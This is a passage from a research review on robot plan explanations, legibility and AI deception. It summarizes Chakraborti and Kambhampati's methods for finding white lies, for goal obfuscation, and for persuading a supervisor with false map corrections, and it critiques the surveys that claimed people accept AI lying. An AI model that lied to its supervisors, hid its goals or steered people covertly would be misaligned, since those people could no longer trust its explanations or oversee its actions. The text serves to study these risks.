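Sreedharan and colleagues translate the whole problem into classical planning, so a standard planner can solve it. They prove that finding a valid plan of this kind is no harder than classical planning in terms of complexity class. But a valid plan only has to work in both models, and the person may still think the robot could have done better.

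In *Planning with mental models* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues combine the two lines of work. They use self-explaining plans to find the best trade-off between explanation and explicability during planning, without searching through the differences between the models. The evidence from people again comes from the search-and-rescue setting.

A designer can also make a robot behave more explicably by changing its surroundings. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) includes a method for designing such environments. The book credits Chakraborti as the "driving force" behind several of its topics.

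Other recent work focuses on what the robot should say and when. The robot in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) explains an action if it is likely to surprise the user. It assumes that people expect actions that follow from their orders, or that usually go together, such as opening a door and moving through it. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), the robot tells the user about as few of its actions as it can while bringing the user's expectations within a set distance of its own model. Both methods rely on a model of the user's expectations, as Chakraborti's do.

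### Expected, predictable and legible

By 2018, researchers were using "explicable", "predictable", "legible" and "transparent" for overlapping and sometimes conflicting ideas. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues wrote their taxonomy, which appeared at a planning conference in 2019, to separate these ideas.

| Property | What the observer knows | What the plan does |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | The goal | Comes close to what the observer expects |
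| Predictable | The goal | Leaves few possible ways to continue |
| Legible, or transparent | A list of possible goals | Narrows down the goal |

They illustrate the differences with a robot that crosses a grid and can't go backwards. Suppose its goal is two cells to the right and one cell up. All three shortest routes are explicable. If the robot goes up first, only one shortest route remains, so the observer can predict the rest. If it goes right first, two remain, so an explicable plan can still be hard to predict.

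A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. In another of their grids, the robot avoids the direct route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. The observer doesn't know this and finds the detour odd, but once the robot is on it, there is only one way to finish.

Legibility matters when the observer doesn't know the goal. If there are three possible goals, a first move that fits only one of them is legible. Legibility is mainly useful while the robot is still moving, since the goal is often obvious once it arrives.

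Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people will need explicable behavior less as they get used to a robot's quirks. But predictability and legibility would still help with coordination even if the person had a perfect model of the robot. They also cite a study by Anca Dragan and colleagues in which legible motion suited collaboration better than predictable motion.

In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), Sreedharan, Kulkarni, Chakraborti and colleagues argue that the properties are less independent than these definitions suggest. Standard measures of legibility assume that observers are sure the robot's goal is on their list of possible goals. A strange detour then counts as legible if it makes even less sense for the other goals. They add another possibility to the list, that the robot is doing something the observer doesn't understand.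 A plan is explicable to the extent that the observer doesn't reach this conclusion.

They tested the idea with an online study of an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail. One group saw a roundabout path that ruled out the mail, which, under standard measures, counts as strong evidence for coffee. Of the 30 participants in this group who passed a check on the rules, 27 said the robot was fetching neither. A second group saw a more natural path, and 28 of 31 correctly chose coffee. This supports their claim that inexplicable plans are also illegible, at least when people have some reason for doubt. The researchers gave participants a reason by mentioning that the robot might have other tasks and by adding a plant and a trash bin to the picture.

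Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, use the taxonomy's definition of legibility and generate legible plans with standard planning software. They find that more legible plans are generally less efficient, so their method needs a term to balance the two. They measure legibility in the observer's model of the robot, as Chakraborti's approach would require. But they assume that every plan the robot makes has a valid counterpart in that model, which excludes cases like the blocked door.

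### Hiding a goal or a plan

A robot that can estimate how its behavior looks to an observer can also use that estimate to hide what it is doing. The second half of the taxonomy covers such concealment, mostly by reversing the measures in the first half. Goal obfuscation, also called privacy, is the reverse of legibility, and the planner looks for behavior that fits as many goals as possible. Plan obfuscation is the reverse of predictability, and the robot's first actions leave many ways to continue.

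Security is a stricter form of privacy. Suppose an observer can't see part of the grid, and the robot's visible movements fit two goals. The robot's goal is private, but an observer with a copy of the planner can run it with each goal and see which one produces those movements. A secure planner prevents this by producing the same visible movements for both goals.

Obfuscation leaves the observer unsure, while deception may also make a decoy goal look more likely than the real one. Chakraborti and colleagues state that a deceptive plan is always obfuscating, but the measures in the 2020 paper imply otherwise. Deception increases as the observer gives less probability to the truth, while obfuscation increases with the observer's uncertainty.

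| Observer's belief in the real goal and two decoys | Probability of the truth | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | Highest possible |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | None |

In the second row, the observer is certain that the agent is pursuing a decoy goal, so the plan is as deceptive as possible and doesn't obfuscate at all. The later measures draw the more useful distinction between deception and obfuscation, because an unsure observer may look for more information, while one who is confidently wrong has no reason to.

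The taxonomy also identifies a gap in the research on hiding goals and plans. In the work it covers, the agent and the observer share the same model of the task, and the observer is limited only in what they can see or compute. Most of the cooperative research instead assumes that the observer sees every action but has a different model. Neither covered a robot that misleads the commander by exploiting their outdated map.

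## How an AI agent could lie, and whether people would accept it

A robot that can correct a commander's map can also falsify it, unless its corrections are required to be true. At the end of their 2017 paper on model reconciliation, Chakraborti and colleagues noted that dropping this requirement would let a planner deceive people with "alternative explanations". They acknowledged the ethical concerns but thought white lies had received too little study. In 2019, Chakraborti and Kambhampati wrote two papers on the subject, one on how an agent could find such lies and the other on whether people would accept them.

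### Two true corrections or one false one

In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a robot inside a damaged building and its supervisor, Dave, who is outside. Dave asks for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot sends him a plan that goes through the pump and fan room, and Dave asks why, because his map shows a direct way in from the engine room.

Rubble blocks the way in two places, so the true answer has to give Dave two corrections, but a single false correction would also satisfy him.

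| What the robot tells Dave | Corrections | Type |
|---|---|---|
| There is rubble in these two places | 2 | True (an MCE) |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | 1 | Lie of omission |
| Rubble blocks that door | 1 | Lie of commission |
| There is a Wumpus in that area (a monster from a classic AI puzzle) | 1 | Lie of commission, with an invented object |

Each of these answers makes the robot's plan optimal in Dave's model, so the lies meet the same completeness requirement as the true explanation. But in the storeroom example, one true correction is enough, so a lie would not make the explanation shorter.

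A "lie of omission" here means that the robot denies something its model contains, such as a door or one of its own abilities, whereas the term usually means keeping quiet about something. In a lie of commission, the robot asserts something that its model doesn't contain. Whether a lie counts as omission or commission depends partly on how the programmer wrote the model. To claim falsely that a door is blocked, the robot denies an entry if the model lists clear doors, but makes one up if it lists blocked doors.

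In all of these cases the robot's plan really is the best one available. Chakraborti and Kambhampati then drop that condition too. They define a "persuasion process" that takes only the person's model and a plan, and looks for any model in which the plan is optimal. The kind of search that finds white lies for good plans could therefore also be used to justify a bad plan.

### Searching for a lie

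When a robot searches for something truthful to say, its target is its own model, so it only has to consider the places where the person's model differs, whereas a search for lies has no such target. Suppose each model has 30 statements and 10 statements appear in only one of the two, which makes 35 distinct statements in total. The robot can reach 2^10, or 1,024, models by telling the truth, but 2^35, or about 34 billion, if it can assert or deny any of the 35 statements. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that telling the truth is computationally easier, as they think it is for people.

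That comparison describes the worst case. The size of the search does not reliably prevent lying, because a planner that tries short explanations first may find a lie sooner than the truth. Often the reason to lie is that the lie is shorter. In the example, there are 35 ways to make one change of any kind and 45 ways to combine two of the ten true corrections. If a single lie would work but the truth takes two corrections, the planner checks at most 36 models to find the lie and up to 56 to find the truth, counting the starting model in both cases.

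Lies of omission are the easiest to find because the robot only removes statements, although this doesn't always make the plan optimal. A lie about a Wumpus is harder to find because neither model contains one. For such lies, the authors suggest borrowing from research on automated storytelling, which uses a dictionary of related words to invent plausible new actions. Sreedharan and colleagues later suggested language models for the same purpose.

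### Misleading people without a false statement

A minimal explanation is true, but it deliberately leaves some of the listener's errors uncorrected. Later in the story, Dave learns that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot then has to add that rubble blocks that route too. Until then, Dave might have relied on the faulty part of his map in other decisions. Chakraborti and Kambhampati say it is unclear what a robot should do about these errors.

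If the robot climbs over the rubble and takes the route Dave expects, he asks no questions and learns nothing about the damage. The robot might also have a different goal, which in the authors' joking example is to relax by the pool after a day of searching. The best plan for that goal is the same as the best plan for taking the photo, so Dave sees what he expected. The definition of an explicable plan compares the robot's behavior with Dave's expectations but doesn't require the robot to have the goal he assumes.

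Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that a designer would have to program all of these behaviors on purpose, except for the omissions in minimal explanations. This is true of planners that search an explicit model, but not of systems that learn their behavior. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, a paper on negotiation, quotes a 2017 report on Facebook's dialogue agents, which had not been designed to deceive but learned to feign interest in something worthless to them so that they could give it up later as a concession.

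### Lying for the good of the team

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati return to the preprint's argument about well-meant deception and distinguish it from value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend. Research on value alignment mostly concerns agents with the wrong goal, but an agent that deceives in this way has the right one. Chakraborti and Kambhampati therefore expect the remedy to come from a collective decision about ethics, since there is no faulty algorithm to repair.

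One could reply that a goal of "team performance" that gives no weight to honesty is misspecified. The authors come close to conceding this in their other paper, where they say that deception is hard to justify over repeated interactions without some way to measure its effect on trust. But the disagreement is partly about words, since on either view a designer who rewards only mission success may get a robot that lies.

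To find out what people think of such behavior, Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to consider three scenarios in which two teammates search an earthquake-damaged building for victims. The payment was $1, according to their 2018 preprint.

- **Belief shaping.** One teammate falsely reports that an area is "already explored and is all clear". This steers the other toward a different part of the floor and saves them from having to negotiate who goes where.
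- **White lies.** One teammate asks why the other is taking such a roundabout route. A true explanation would have to list several piles of rubble, so the other falsely says that a particular door is blocked.
- **Stigmergy**, or steering a teammate by changing the surroundings. One teammate needs to get through a locked door and has no key. By blocking the other's path, they force the other to open that door and then go through it too. The other ends up with a more costly route and doesn't know why.

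In the survey's three versions, 49 people imagined misleading a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 imagined misleading a robot. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the behavior was fine, then rated it again assuming that a replay would probably reveal it to the teammate. For the white-lie scenario, they also rated a true summary, that the left and right blocks had no connection in the upper part of the map. The planner had not used this fact when choosing the route.

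| Behavior | First response | If the teammate would probably find out |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shaping | Split between agreement and disagreement in all three versions | Little change |
| White lie | Mostly positive, with about 60% in favor when misleading a robot | No longer positive, except when misleading a robot |
| True summary not used in planning | With a human teammate, over half in favor and 15% opposed; support about 10 points higher when a robot explains, and 20 when a robot is the listener | No such question |
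| Stigmergy | Ambivalent with a human teammate, more positive when a robot does it, about 60% in favor when misleading a robot | Lower, but with the same order |

Across all the questions, responses clustered at the two ends of the scale, for or against. The overall results were almost identical whether a person or a robot misled a human, and about 10 percentage points more positive when a person misled a robot.

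### Does the public favor lying?

ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) reported that "public perception is positive toward AI lying for the greater good" and quoted Kambhampati as saying the study gave a sense of when people are "willing to be told white lies". The survey supports much weaker conclusions than these.

Only 50 of the 147 participants considered an AI that misleads a person, and they did so as outside observers. The others imagined misleading someone themselves. Nobody imagined being misled, so the survey can't show when people are willing to be told white lies. The most favorable responses came from people who imagined lying to a robot, and those responses don't address whether a robot may lie to people.

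The difference in viewpoint also makes the versions hard to compare. The authors infer from the nearly identical results that people don't mind whether a human or a robot does the manipulating. But participants were excusing their own conduct in one version and judging someone else's in the other. People might be harsher on robots but more lenient when they are not the ones lying, and the two effects could cancel out.

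The wording also favors lying, because participants rated statements that present its benefit as a fact, such as "It is fine to provide this untrue information since it achieves greater teaming performance". In a real search, a false "all clear" could be disastrous if the sender never went on to search the area. The stigmergy questions use the same phrase about untrue information, although nobody in that scenario says anything, so it is unclear what participants thought they were rating.

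Chakraborti and Kambhampati are more careful than the news story. They say that support was greatest when the teammate wouldn't find out, and that people were reluctant to break the usual norms if they would be caught, unless the victim was a robot. But when they say most participants were "positive or neutral", they count people with no opinion alongside supporters. They limit the finding to "the abstract level of the thought experiment" in the preprint, but not in the conclusion of the published version.

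The true summary was short and explained the route, and only 15 percent of participants with a human teammate opposed it. Sreedharan and colleagues note that one could call such an explanation a kind of lie, because the planner never used it, but most participants didn't mind. In the white-lie scenario, the team could have saved time without saying anything false. The belief-shaping scenario has a similar solution, since the request "please search the right side" is no longer than the lie.

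A later survey of nearly 500 people separated the kinds of lie more clearly. According to Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, participants accepted a robot's lie about the outside world if it spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports that they disapproved most of hidden deceptions, such as a cleaning robot that secretly films. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's example of a lie of omission, a robot denying that it has an ability, is the kind participants did not accept. Their example of a false report that a door is blocked is about the outside world, but the lie saves time and doesn't spare anyone pain.

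### The comparison with doctors

Chakraborti and Kambhampati look for guidance in medicine, which they suggest is perhaps the only human setting where people have considered white lies acceptable or even necessary. An ancient Hippocratic text tells physicians to work calmly, "concealing most things from the patient", because many patients have got worse after hearing about their condition. In the nineteenth century, the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a patient has no more right to all of the doctor's knowledge than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag.

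A robot with better sensors or more computing power might be in a similar position to the doctor. The authors ask whether people should accept the patient's role, and admit that their own position is "similarly patronizing". The argument assumes that the robot is competent and can predict what its lie will do. In their discussion of the survey, Sreedharan and colleagues point out that even a well-informed robot may have a faulty sensor or overlook something. They expect people to forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie that went wrong.

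Placebos are the best medical argument for deception, because a treatment with no clinical effect of its own can still relieve symptoms. But the ethical guidance the authors cite restricts placebos to rare cases where the condition responds well to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient has a strong need for some prescription. Placebos also depend on trust, which declines as people learn that doctors use them. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this cumulative harm. It is a serious problem for a robot that works with the same people every day, because a lie that helps with one task may make them doubt true explanations later.

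A patient who doesn't know the truth also can't properly consent to treatment. The authors cite an English case from 1767 over a surgeon who rebroke a patient's leg without permission, and one from 2004 in which a surgeon was held liable for not mentioning a 1 to 2 percent risk of paralysis. The patient in the 2004 case didn't have to prove that she would have refused the operation if she had known the risk. Support for withholding the truth has fallen among both doctors and patients.

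The comparison fails because patients and people who work with robots expect different things. Patients know their relationship with the doctor is unequal, have some idea of their part in it, and expect to regain their independence when they recover. People who work with a robot generally have no such understanding, and the inequality may never end. Medicine is therefore a weaker precedent for lying robots than the Hippocratic text suggests, and its more recent history counts against them.

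### What the authors recommend

In the conclusion of *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati give designers two options. Designers can avoid deceptive behavior because of the repercussions when something goes wrong. Or they can get people's consent beforehand to possibly being deceived by the agent for the greater good, and expect this to affect the relationship in the long term. Chakraborti and Kambhampati say that anyone who deploys these techniques must show "legitimate gains" over repeated interactions. Neither paper tests for such gains.

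Consent would also change the situation that participants were rating. Someone who has agreed that a robot may lie knows that any of its explanations could be false. In the survey, support for white lies to humans disappeared once the teammate was likely to find out. People might accept the possibility of lies more easily than the discovery of a particular one, but the survey didn't test this. Consent may also make the lies less useful, because Dave would have a reason to ask for proof that the door is blocked.

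### Must robots lie, or must they never?

Will Bridewell, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and Alistair Isaac, who teaches mind and cognition at the University of Edinburgh, take a firmer position in their essay subtitled "Why Robots Need to Deceive (and How)", published in the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite it for the view that learning to deceive is both desirable and necessary for some agents. The survey scenarios don't show that deception is necessary, since two of the three lies have short, honest substitutes.

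In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose holding AI systems to a higher standard of truthfulness than people. Under their proposal, a system should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements it could feasibly have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. The rule applies whatever the speaker's motive, so a lie for the good of the team would break it.

They give several reasons for treating AI differently. Laws against lying often require an intent to deceive, which is hard to establish for a machine. A machine may not care about its reputation, and one system could tell personalized lies to millions of people. High standards may also be easier to enforce for AI, since inspectors can test a system before release and record its output. And people may have a stronger claim than machines to be allowed to lie, for example to protect their privacy.

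Evans and colleagues cite Chakraborti and Kambhampati's work when they discuss beneficial falsehoods, and accept that a ban would have drawbacks. They propose three ways to reduce these. A system can label fiction and simplifications as such. It can refuse to comment, if it does so consistently enough that a refusal reveals nothing. Regulators can also allow controlled exceptions, such as undercover police work with a court order. A rescue robot short of bandwidth could use the first method by giving a simplified reason and saying that it is simplified.

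Evans and colleagues' rule covers only some of Chakraborti and Kambhampati's cases. It forbids the false "all clear" and the invented blocked door, but it doesn't forbid a robot from blocking a teammate's path, leaving an error on the map or taking an expected route for a hidden reason, because none of these involves a false statement. Evans and colleagues chose the narrow rule because a broader one against misleading people would be difficult to define and enforce. They suggest that users could detect some misleading statements by asking follow-up questions, but Dave has no reason to question a plan that looks normal.

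### Lies that nobody relies on

The negotiation paper, *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, takes a position between these two. It holds that a lie is wrong when the speaker has invited the listener's trust and then breaches it. A car dealer who falsely says that $24,500 is the lowest possible price does nothing wrong, at least in the United States, because buyers don't take such statements at face value. But it would be wrong for the dealer to lie about whether a mechanic has certified the airbags, because buyers are entitled to rely on the answer.

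The invitation depends on social convention, so a sales robot's lie might be permissible in the United States but not in Scandinavia, where negotiators may expect full disclosure. People may also trust a chatbot on subjects where they would doubt a human dealer. The paper therefore proposes surveying people about what they expect of AI in each setting.

On this view, the rescue robot's white lie looks much more like the lie about airbags. Dave asks a sincere question and has good reason to expect a true answer. The robot's lie also works only because he believes it, whereas the dealer's lie is harmless because the buyer doesn't believe it. An explanation that nobody relied on would not explain anything, so the trust-based view is a poor defense of lies in explanations.

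### How persuasive are false explanations?

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how false explanations affect people, whereas the survey measured opinions about lying. The 589 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their ratings. Some saw only a label of true or false, and others also saw an explanation. The feedback was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive.

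For news headlines, deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by a further 0.72. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly more resistant. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that some people who were confident in their own knowledge were even more susceptible.

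The experiment used headlines instead of plans, and the researchers selected the explanations from the output of GPT-3, a model that is now several generations old. They also had not preregistered the comparison between honest and deceptive explanations. Still, the result is direct evidence that a false reason can do more damage than a false statement alone, which is relevant here because a robot that lies about its plan is giving a false reason.

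Deceptive explanations had less effect when they were logically invalid, meaning that they didn't support the conclusion. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to spot bad reasoning. This would be little help against the lies in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, because the planner uses a lie only if the plan would be optimal were the lie true. If the door to the pool really were blocked, the robot's route would be the best one. Dave could check every step of the reasoning and find nothing wrong, so he would have to check the door itself to discover the lie.
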